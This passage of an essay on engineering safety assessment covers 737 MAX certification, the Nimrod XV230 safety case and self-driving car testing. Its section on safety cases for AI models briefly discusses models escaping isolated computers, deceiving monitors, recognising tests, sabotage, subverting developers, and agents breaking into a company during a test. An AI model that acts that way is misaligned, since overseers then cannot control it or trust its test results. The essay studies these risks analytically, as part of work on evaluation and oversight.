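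The result depended heavily on how many crews would respond correctly. The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 would follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If half had failed, the expected number of crashes before July would have been about one. The FAA already had some reason to doubt its assumption, because one of the two crews known to have faced a false activation had crashed. If 99% of crews could cope, the chance of at least one crash in two attempts was only 2%. That figure overstates the evidence against the assumption, because nobody would have been counting false activations if there had been no crash. The FAA could also argue that neither crew had seen the directive, but it had no measurements to support the 99% figure.

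At a hearing in December 2019, the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, defended the decision not to ground the fleet, according to Aerospace America. He told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the crash, but he later wrote that the agency had known that a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said the agency relied on pilots as part of the system. He also said he was not familiar with the details of the calculation.

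Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences to review the FAA's risk assessment method. The Academies' experts made 13 recommendations in 2022, but the FAA would not discuss the 2018 calculation with them, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA had no formal training in the method and only one recognized expert in it, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

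### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, where employees called authorized representatives checked the work on the agency's behalf. The FAA had at first kept the review of two safety analyses covering MCAS in-house, but handed both to Boeing in the last months before certification. FAA specialists wrote 88 papers on particular features of the aircraft, none of them about MCAS.

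Boeing had encouraged this lack of interest. In 2013, its employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots to move from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training.

The FAA had delegated work on this scale before. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) argued that regulators can't avoid doing so. Judging whether a design is safe means interpreting the rules and the test results, which takes knowledge that engineers get only by working on the design. The FAA would lack that knowledge even with unlimited money, so it finds out which engineers are competent, honest and respected by their colleagues, and lets them judge the aircraft. Downer calls this second-order regulation.

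He cites a 1989 review of the FAA's work on the Boeing 747-400. The branches responsible for advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of the test plans, while those responsible for structures, a more familiar field, had delegated the least. This pattern fits his explanation, although a shortage of software specialists at the FAA would also produce it.

Critics object that these engineers are paid by the company they are checking. Downer thought this mattered less than critics supposed, because nobody had a workable alternative and because crashes can ruin manufacturers. A series of DC-10 accidents in the 1970s and 1980s scared off customers, and the aircraft's maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer admitted that a company whose future depended on a new aircraft might accept more risk.

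The evidence from the MAX supports a stronger criticism of delegation than Downer made. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was an authorized representative, the kind of insider who is supposed to pass doubts on to the FAA. He did not do so, and no rule required him to. The foreign regulators and their American colleagues reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. They also thought that if FAA staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have noticed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. If so, the staff needed information from Boeing more than hands-on experience.

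In other cases, managers overruled the technical judgement of FAA specialists. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, thought the MAX's rudder cable needed more protection from the debris of a broken engine, but managers approved the design. In February 2019, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the company's plan to remove lightning protection from the wings of the 787. Managers reversed the decision a week later. By then, Boeing had built about 40 sets of wings without the protection. The committee saw these cases as signs of Boeing's influence over the agency. Managers are entitled to overrule their staff, and the specialists may have been too cautious, but lack of expertise doesn't explain these decisions.

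The system had also changed since the period Downer studied. The FAA used to select and supervise individual engineers itself, but from 2009 Boeing appointed and managed its own representatives. This left the FAA, which depends on knowing whom to trust, further removed from the people it relied on.

Congress reversed some of this delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each representative a company appoints, and the agency may not delegate work on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and forbids managers to interfere with representatives. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its representatives, which made retaliation against them harder but still possible.

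In 2019 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, then let it resume part of that work in September 2025. Delegation continued under all of these changes, which mostly deal with who the representatives are, what they must disclose and who can put pressure on them. So Congress in effect accepted Downer's description of the FAA's job, but took conflicts of interest more seriously than he did.

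### Leveson's control loops

Nancy Leveson, whose criticisms of Perrow came up earlier, has developed a way of analysing accidents that treats safety as a problem of control, which she describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A controller, which may be a pilot, a program, a manager or a regulator, acts on something to keep it within safe limits. The controller needs feedback about the effect of its actions and an accurate picture of the thing it controls. If the feedback or the picture is wrong, an accident can happen without any part failing, as with the Mars Polar Lander.

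Analysts ask how each control action could be dangerous: if it is missing, comes when it isn't needed, comes too early or too late, stops too soon, or lasts too long. For MCAS, the action is moving the stabilizer to lower the nose. When the angle-of-attack vane is working, the nose drops, the angle of attack falls, the vane registers the change and MCAS stops. With a faulty vane, the loop runs as follows.

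| Step | What happens | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | One vane sends a falsely high angle | Comparison with the other vane |
| Picture of the aircraft | The software registers an angle that is too high | A check against other instruments |
| Action | The stabilizer moves nose-down | A limit low enough for the elevators to overcome |
| Effect | The nose drops, but the reading stays high | A check that the action is having an effect |
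| Repetition | The pilots trim back, and five seconds later the stabilizer moves again | A limit of one activation |

The pilots were also controllers, but most of them did not know that MCAS existed, so they could not accurately understand what was moving the stabilizer. The FAA was a controller of Boeing, and its understanding of MCAS was based on the 0.6-degree version. Boeing eventually added several of the missing safeguards. The new software compares readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, activates once per event and leaves the pilots enough elevator power to recover.

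The MAX accidents only partly fit Leveson's theory, because a sensor did fail. A fault tree, like control analysis, would have shown that one vane could set off MCAS, and Boeing's engineers had noticed this without either method. Control analysis is more useful for examining the repeated activations and what the pilots knew, which a list of component failures can easily omit. But almost any accident can be described afterwards as a failure of control, just as almost any can be called epistemic, so the method shows its value only if analysts use it to find flawed control loops before an aircraft flies.

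### The dispute over Flight 302

Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau published its final report in December 2022. It found that MCAS had forced the nose down because of a false reading from the left vane, and that Boeing had not given pilots the information or training they needed. The bureau attributed the false reading to an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture.

The NTSB and France's BEA agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about MCAS but objected that they had said too little about the crew. The pilots had switched off the trim motor, as the procedure required. But they had left the engines near takeoff power, and the aircraft was soon flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The flight data indicate that they switched the motor back on, after which MCAS lowered the nose for the last time. The NTSB thought the probable cause should include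 the airline's failure to prepare its crews in the four months since the FAA's directive. The BEA criticized the crew's coordination and their control of speed and thrust.

The agencies also disagreed about the sensor. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off just after takeoff. It relied partly on an analysis in which the sensor's manufacturer matched the recorded data to that kind of damage.

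The NTSB complained that the Ethiopian investigators had included only a link to an outdated version of its comments, although ICAO's rules entitled the NTSB to have its comments added to the report. Both agencies then published their comments themselves.

All three countries had a stake in how the crash was explained, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline, Boeing is American, and a French company makes the engines jointly with GE. But the facts about thrust and speed are not seriously disputed, and they count as contributing factors under ICAO's broad definition. Leaving them out makes it harder for other airlines to learn from the crash. These facts do not excuse the design, and the NTSB itself had written in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

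Evidence could settle whether a manufacturing fault or a bird strike broke the vane, and the answer has practical consequences because other aircraft might have the same fault. It matters less to the case against MCAS, because whatever broke this vane, Boeing had good reason to expect that some sensors would fail. According to the committee, CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair or adjustment.

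### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at nearly 15,000 feet, soon after the plane left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The seats beside it were empty and nobody died.

Early reports suggested that the bolts holding the plug had been missing. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found this strange because it was so ordinary. He wrote that nearly all airliner failures that come from the manufacturer are epistemic accidents like Aloha's, which he now calls "rational accidents". This case was different because nobody at Boeing could reasonably have believed that a door plug was safe without bolts.

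Downer suspected that Boeing's culture had changed. He argued that a company that forgets bolts is unlikely to keep making the cautious, expensive design choices that he believes make airliners reliable. He warned against drawing large conclusions from small samples, but thought the MAX crashes, which he also attributed to avoidable design shortcomings, were further signs of this change.

The NTSB's investigation, completed in June 2025, found that the fuselage had reached Boeing's factory with damaged rivets near the plug. In September 2023, workers removed four bolts and opened the plug so that others could replace the rivets. Nobody created the required record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts, and someone closed the plug without them. Only one member of the door team had opened a plug before, and he was on vacation. The aircraft made about 150 flights while the plug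 gradually moved upwards.

One missing record was enough to disable all four bolts, so they provided less redundancy than their number suggests. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. The NTSB also found that Boeing had repeatedly broken its own rules for removing parts, and that the FAA's audits had failed to make the company stop. These findings support Downer's view that the bolts were not an isolated slip, although they concern the factory floor more than the strategic choices he was worried about. They also count against the FAA more clearly than MCAS does, because inspectors did not need an engineer's feel for the design to see that Boeing's removal records were incomplete. Downer thought a regulator could do this part of the job, checking whether a manufacturer follows its own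 procedures.

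## The loss of Nimrod XV230 and the written safety case

Boeing apparently never showed the FAA its evidence that pilots might react too slowly to a runaway stabilizer. In several dangerous industries, British regulators require companies to put their assumptions and evidence into one written argument, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

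The argument in a safety case can still be wrong. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft whose safety case was only about a year old, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped through the loosely fitted cover left in the valve's place and exploded. The walls between the platform's modules could hold back a fire but not an explosion, and the blast wrecked the control room. The fires that followed killed most of the 167 people who died.

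A government inspector had visited the Piper Alpha oil platform only weeks before the 1988 explosion. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections superficial. He also objected to the detailed rules behind them, because a company could obey every rule without asking what an explosion in one module would do to the next. In 1990 he recommended that each operator identify the major hazards of its own platform and show how it controlled them. Britain already expected this of nuclear sites and, since 1984, of large chemical plants. Regulations extended the requirement to offshore platforms in 1992.

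### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose that a hot-air pipe runs through a compartment where fuel might leak.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fuel that leaks into this compartment will not catch fire |
| Evidence | In tests, the outside of the pipe's insulation never got hotter than 120°C |
| Argument | This fuel does not ignite on surfaces cooler than 200°C, so touching the pipe can't ignite it |

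A full case contains hundreds of such steps, each supporting a larger claim, up to the claim that the whole aircraft is acceptably safe. Once the argument is written down, readers can look for flaws in it. In this example, the conclusion could be false even if the measurement were accurate, because fuel might reach bare metal through a gap in the insulation.

### The hot pipe on the Nimrod

The Nimrod was a submarine-hunting aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. Its crews saved fuel on long patrols by shutting down one or two engines, and restarted them with hot air from the others. The air travelled through a "cross-feed" duct at around 400°C. Part of the duct ran through a compartment next to a fuel tank, and the duct's insulation had gaps.

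Designers had created the danger in three steps over twenty years. They installed the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 they added a cooling system that ran on the same hot air, so part of the duct could stay hot for long stretches of a flight. In about 1989 they made in-flight refuelling a permanent feature, and refuelling could make a tank overflow and send fuel along the outside of the fuselage.

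XV230 caught fire minutes after refuelling in the air, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to fuel touching an exposed part of the hot duct. Investigators could not be certain whether the fuel had overflowed from a tank or leaked from a pipe coupling. The compartment had no fire extinguisher, and the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first alarm.

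### How the safety case was written

Three organizations produced the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, identified and assessed the hazards. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team was the customer and had to finish the work. QinetiQ, a company formed from government laboratories, was the ministry's independent adviser.

BAE listed a fire in this compartment as a hazard but rated a fuel leak there "improbable", even though the fleet was recording dozens of fuel leaks a year. It also assumed that the duct was under pressure only during engine starts, which had not been true since the cooling system was added.

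When BAE presented its work as finished in 2004, about 40% of the hazards were still "open", meaning that nobody had shown they were under control. About 30% were "unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated how serious they were. For many of these, BAE recommended only further work. Reporting hazards as open is acceptable, since an honest list of unfinished work is useful to the customer. But Charles Haddon-Cave, who later investigated, found that BAE had deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from the ministry.

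The ministry had hired QinetiQ to catch problems like this. QinetiQ's representative attended a key meeting without having read BAE's reports, and QinetiQ then supported signing off the work. The ministry's team also accepted the result. It had given the job of managing the safety case to a fairly junior person and did not supervise him properly.

Behind all this was a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That record was weak evidence of safety. If 30 aircraft fly for 30 years without a fire of this kind, they accumulate 900 aircraft-years. By the rule of three, that excludes only rates above about one fire per 300 aircraft-years, and at that rate the fleet would lose an aircraft every ten years. The years before the refuelling modification also shouldn't count, because the aircraft was different then. Only 12 years passed between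 the modification and the start of the safety case, which makes 360 aircraft-years for 30 aircraft. That can't exclude a rate of one fire every four years.

### Haddon-Cave's diagnosis

The ministry's Board of Inquiry investigated the probable cause of the fire. In late 2007, the government asked Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, to examine the wider reasons for the loss. He took about 20 months and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. He had no statutory powers, worked in the ministry's offices and borrowed some of its staff. Even so, Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought Haddon-Cave's conclusions and his naming of incompetent people left no doubt about his independence.

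In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and saved the aircraft. He blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism for the flaws in the actual safety case, which he called "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*).

Haddon-Cave thought many other military safety cases had similar faults. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reprints part of his list of these faults. Their writers left out the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, ignored the effects of age, and wrote to reach the answer everyone wanted. Auditors checked how a team had produced the document instead of whether it was right, and the finished document then went unused. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the documents "risk cases" and wanted them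 to be short, easy to understand, and written by the organization that would use them.

He also blamed years of cuts and reorganization at the ministry, which had shifted managers' attention from airworthiness to budgets. He listed twelve parallels with the loss of the shuttle Columbia. The parallels are suggestive, but he had read the Columbia report, so his inquiry was not independent of earlier theories. The Columbia board's inquiry was not independent of Vaughan's theories either.

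### Leveson's objection and the search for defeaters

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, whose control-loop method came up in the previous section, argued that having to show that a system is safe leads people to notice and favour evidence that it is. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis, and then remove the dangers they find.

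The Nimrod safety case fits her objection well. BAE's team expected to find a safe aircraft, and they rated a leak improbable without properly checking the leak records. But their first task was to identify hazards, and they found the right one before misjudging it, so people who believe an aircraft is safe can do a poor hazard analysis too.

Defenders of safety cases reply that certification always depends on an argument, whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a regulator can't check an unstated argument for bias. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lists objectives without fully explaining why meeting them makes software safe enough, so in 2015 Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer, tried to reconstruct the argument behind it.

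As a remedy, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked people who write safety cases to look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby later did the same in a method called Assurance 2.0. There are three main ways to attack the argument about the hot pipe.

| Target | Possible defeater |
|---|---|
| The claim | Fuel has already caught fire in this compartment on another aircraft |
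| The evidence | Testers measured new insulation, but old insulation soaks up fuel |
| The step between them | The insulation has gaps, so its temperature says nothing about the bare metal |

Authors then have to answer each defeater with evidence, change the design, or admit that the doubt remains. Confidence in the claim grows as they eliminate reasons to doubt it, which is close to what Leveson wants.

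The method depends on how well people answer the defeaters. A Nimrod engineer could have written "fuel may leak onto the duct" as a defeater and then dismissed it as improbable, as BAE did with the hazard. The search for defeaters is more convincing when someone with no interest in the outcome does it. Nobody can list every defeater, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

### Do safety cases work?

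Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since safety cases became compulsory, but that is weak evidence that safety cases work. If such disasters happened about once every 20 years before, and that rate had not changed, the chance of none in the 34 years from 1992 to 2026 would still be about 18%. Other things also changed in those years, including the valves that cut off gas to a burning platform, so even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to safety cases.

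NASA commissioned David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill to find out what it means for such cases to "work". Their 2017 report relied largely on the experience of practitioners, many of whom found the method useful. Practitioners know things that outsiders don't, but their approval is weak evidence that the method works, because BAE's team would probably have called its own method useful too.

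It is easier to study whether the arguments are sound. William Greenwell, Knight and two colleagues examined real safety arguments in 2006 and found fallacies in them. Some arguments drew conclusions that their evidence did not support, and others left out important evidence. The arguments came from serious organizations and had been reviewed, which suggests that reviewers miss such mistakes. The study doesn't show how many they miss, because nobody knew how many there were in total.

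An experimenter could measure this by planting known fallacies in a safety case and counting how many reviewers find. Few controlled studies of this kind exist. In 2015 Patrick Graydon, another NASA researcher, surveyed proposals for writing safety arguments in formal logic so that a computer could check them. He found little evidence that this would improve the arguments, and suggested experiments to test whether it would. Formal logic would not have helped much with the Nimrod, because "Leaks are improbable, so fires are improbable" is a reasonable inference from a false premise. A reviewer could have found the mistake only by looking at the leak records.

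Nobody has shown that requiring safety cases prevents accidents, or how reliably reviewers catch bad safety cases. The main reason for requiring them is the plausible idea that people can criticize an argument more easily when it is written down.

### Safety cases for AI models

AI researchers took up safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that companies building the most capable models explain why each one is safe enough to develop or deploy. That year, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues described four arguments a company might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that other safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. A company supports the first argument with tests that the model fails. An obvious objection is that the testers may not have got the model to do its best.

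Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI systems and said a full version could run to hundreds of pages. It doubted that anyone could mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety, but hoped a safety case could put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found the figures hard to produce, but the attempt helped them improve the argument.

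Later that year, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR, an outside research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but criticized some of its reasoning. Unlike the Nimrod's adviser, METR had evidently read the document it was reviewing, since it assessed the argument separately from the conclusion.

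Applying the method to AI raises a problem that BAE did not have. As Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, engineers begin by defining the system's boundary and operating conditions. They usually consider intended use and leave out sabotage and contrived situations. This makes sense for a patrol aircraft, but a general-purpose model's operating conditions don't fit in a short list, and some of its users try to misuse it.

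#### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

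Several senior leaders would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If staff did not acknowledge a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

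Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did and track whether models recognized that they were being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a model recognizes tests, that weakens any argument based on its good results, so OpenAI is looking for an important defeater, or reason to doubt the argument. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

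In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of risks, and he wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, much as airlines study near misses. On the Nimrod, the fatal hazard was listed but wrongly rated, and nobody learned from the fleet's fuel leaks, which were near misses. His suggestion about near misses would therefore have helped more there than his concern about lists.

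By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company relies on several layers of protection, including the model's training, isolated computers and monitoring. Like backup pumps, these layers protect best if they fail independently. A model capable and determined enough to break out of its isolated computer might also deceive the monitor, and its bad intentions would then be a common cause of both failures. OpenAI tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to escape, which provides useful evidence if the models really try.

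#### Outside audits

People inside OpenAI hold all of its vetoes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check AI companies' safety claims using confidential information, including training records and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the whole company as well as individual models. They would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held.

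Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

The proposals would catch some of the Nimrod's faults more easily than others.

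| Fault in the Nimrod's safety case | OpenAI's guidelines | Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors started from the belief that the aircraft was safe | Partly: staff imagine in advance how a run could fail | Partly: auditors choose their own measures |
| BAE left hazards open and unclassified | Probably: leaders review the remaining risks and can refuse | Probably: auditors can ask for the full list |
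| BAE overlooked the record of leaks | Partly: monitoring and incident reviews bring in new data | Probably: auditors can compare claims with internal records |
| The adviser had not read the reports | No: a leader can also approve a case unread | Partly: another body checks the auditors |
| Nobody accounted for age and modifications | Partly: each new run needs its own documents | Probably: old conclusions lapse |

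Better access would not have fixed the fourth fault, because the open hazards were in BAE's own reports and QinetiQ mainly needed to read them. QinetiQ had also been hired by the ministry, not by BAE, the company it was checking. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors who depend on AI companies for their income will be lenient, so they want auditors to be paid in other ways. The Nimrod case suggests that changing who pays would help less than they hope if the customer also wants the work finished. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" would address carelessness more directly, because it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

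A draft law from Anthropic would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to *Kravet från Anthropic*, a Swedish report in Dagens PS. Evaluators who found an imminent danger of catastrophe would have 72 hours to warn the US Department of Commerce, which could ask a federal court to stop the release. This would give outside findings some force, but the threshold is an acute risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A safety case full of unclassified hazards might never meet it.

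OpenAI has begun a smaller experiment. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to complement its safety cases. A team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
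- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each is specific enough for someone to prove wrong, unlike "the Nimrod is safe". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for the conclusions, but it may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

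In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to using safety cases to decide whether AI companies may proceed. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under great pressure to approve. Companies would then carry on as before, now with the reviewers' approval. He also thinks that reviewing each deployment comes too late, because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

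The Nimrod example supports the first part of Westover's argument. The safety case's reviewers could draw on decades of aviation safety engineering, yet they approved a document they had barely examined. Westover would rather restrict AI research immediately, for example by limiting the computing power that companies may spend on it. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, so no one can approve a model on the basis of a bad argument. Someone would still have to judge how strict the limit should be and when to lift it, and Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

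## Self-driving cars: road miles and simulated crashes

Car crashes are far more common than plane crashes or nuclear meltdowns, so the makers of self-driving cars can count many kinds of failure instead of only arguing about them in a safety case. But only about one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a test fleet could drive for years without showing whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

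### The mileage calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculates how many test miles a self-driving fleet would need. It uses the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the 3/p rule gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the result would show only that they were no worse than human drivers. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 578 million.

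Estimating the death rate precisely takes much longer. If testers count x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, they need (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. To have an 80% chance of showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, testers need 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the car is only 5% safer.

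Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the same calculation gives a manageable number of test miles. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human injury rate.

The death rate from human driving has also varied, from about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Depending on which rate testers choose, they would get a figure between 214 and 272 million miles instead of 275 million.

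### What an update does to the evidence

The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Strigini, whose work with Littlewood came up earlier, makes this point in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But developers change the software every few weeks. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that a big software change may bring new problems.

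Littlewood's conservative advice is to start again from zero after every change. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 in the four cities it has served longest. At that pace, a single version would take a year and a half to log 275 million miles. Waymo began replacing one version, released in August 2025, after eleven weeks.

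Starting from zero after an update is harsh, because most of the software stays the same. The conservative Bayesian method described in the section on flight control is a compromise. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an update adds no new way of killing people. After t miles without such a death, the expected addition to the death rate is at most about 0.04/t. It takes about 37 million of these miles to keep the addition below a tenth of the human rate, and Waymo drives that far in about ten weeks.

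### Making rare events common

Simulators help because engineers can run thousands of copies at once, skip empty roads, and replay a near miss with the other car a metre closer. Most of 8.8 billion simulated miles would still be as uneventful as real ones, so engineers gain more by making dangerous situations common in the simulator than by running it faster. They then correct the results for how much rarer those situations are on real roads. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

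Let x be one encounter on the road, such as another car changing lanes, and let p(x) be its probability in real traffic. Let f(x) be 1 if the self-driving car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a crash per encounter is

P = Σ p(x) f(x)

Now choose different probabilities, q(x), that make dangerous encounters more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

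The second sum is an average over encounters drawn with the probabilities q. Testers can therefore draw encounters from q and count each crash as p(x)/q(x) of a crash, a ratio called its weight. The identity holds for any q that gives nonzero probability to every encounter that could end in a crash.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the self-driving car crashes only in those cases, 1 time in 100. The crash rate is then one in a million encounters, so testers using ordinary simulated traffic would need about 50 million encounters to see 50 crashes.

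Instead, they make half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins. In 10,000 runs, they get about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 1 in a million

They have the right answer with 5,000 times fewer runs.

Suppose the car also has a second weakness. In 1 of every 100,000 encounters, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the car hits half of these pedestrians. That adds five crashes per million encounters, bringing the true rate to six. The testers did not think of this weakness, so they left pedestrians in the other half of the runs at their natural frequency. In 10,000 runs, the chance that the car hits a pedestrian at all is about 2.5%.

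About 39 out of 40 such studies would therefore report a rate near one in a million, with a 95% margin of roughly 0.7 to 1.3, although the true rate is six in a million. The fortieth would contain a pedestrian crash with a weight of 2, which would raise its estimate to about 200 in a million. The method is right on average over many studies, but a tester usually has only one, and a narrow margin of error doesn't show that its estimate is too low. The best q would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions, but choosing it requires knowing beforehand which encounters end in a crash.

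### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for those encounters automatically. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a system that warns airliners of collisions, and other researchers later applied it to cars. A search program controls conditions such as a pedestrian's steps or sensor noise and tries to make the car fail. It loses points at each step for improbable choices, and many more if the run ends without a crash, usually in proportion to how far the car was from crashing.

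The penalty for each step is based on the logarithm of its probability. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in a crash, the one with the best score is the most probable. For example, a crash that needs three independent disturbances, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of one in 1,000, so it would score better than a crash that needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in 10,000.

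The search gives engineers specific failures to fix, but it doesn't give them a failure rate, because many unlikely paths to failure can together be more probable than the likeliest one. In 2019, Anthony Corso and colleagues reported that the search also tended to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. They changed the scoring to favour failures that were more varied and more useful.

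### The 2023 Nature study

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling to estimate a crash rate as well as find crashes.

A drive's weight is the product of the weights at each moment, so small differences compound over a long drive. A weight of 1.01 at each of 1,000 moments gives a product of about 21,000, while 0.99 gives about 0.00004. As a result, a few runs can dominate the estimate.

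Feng and his colleagues wanted the simulated drivers to behave normally almost all the time, which keeps the weight at 1, and to become more aggressive only when a crash was possible. They trained the drivers by reinforcement learning, but ordinary traffic is so rarely dangerous that the few useful moments get lost among the rest. So they removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together, which is why they called the method "dense".

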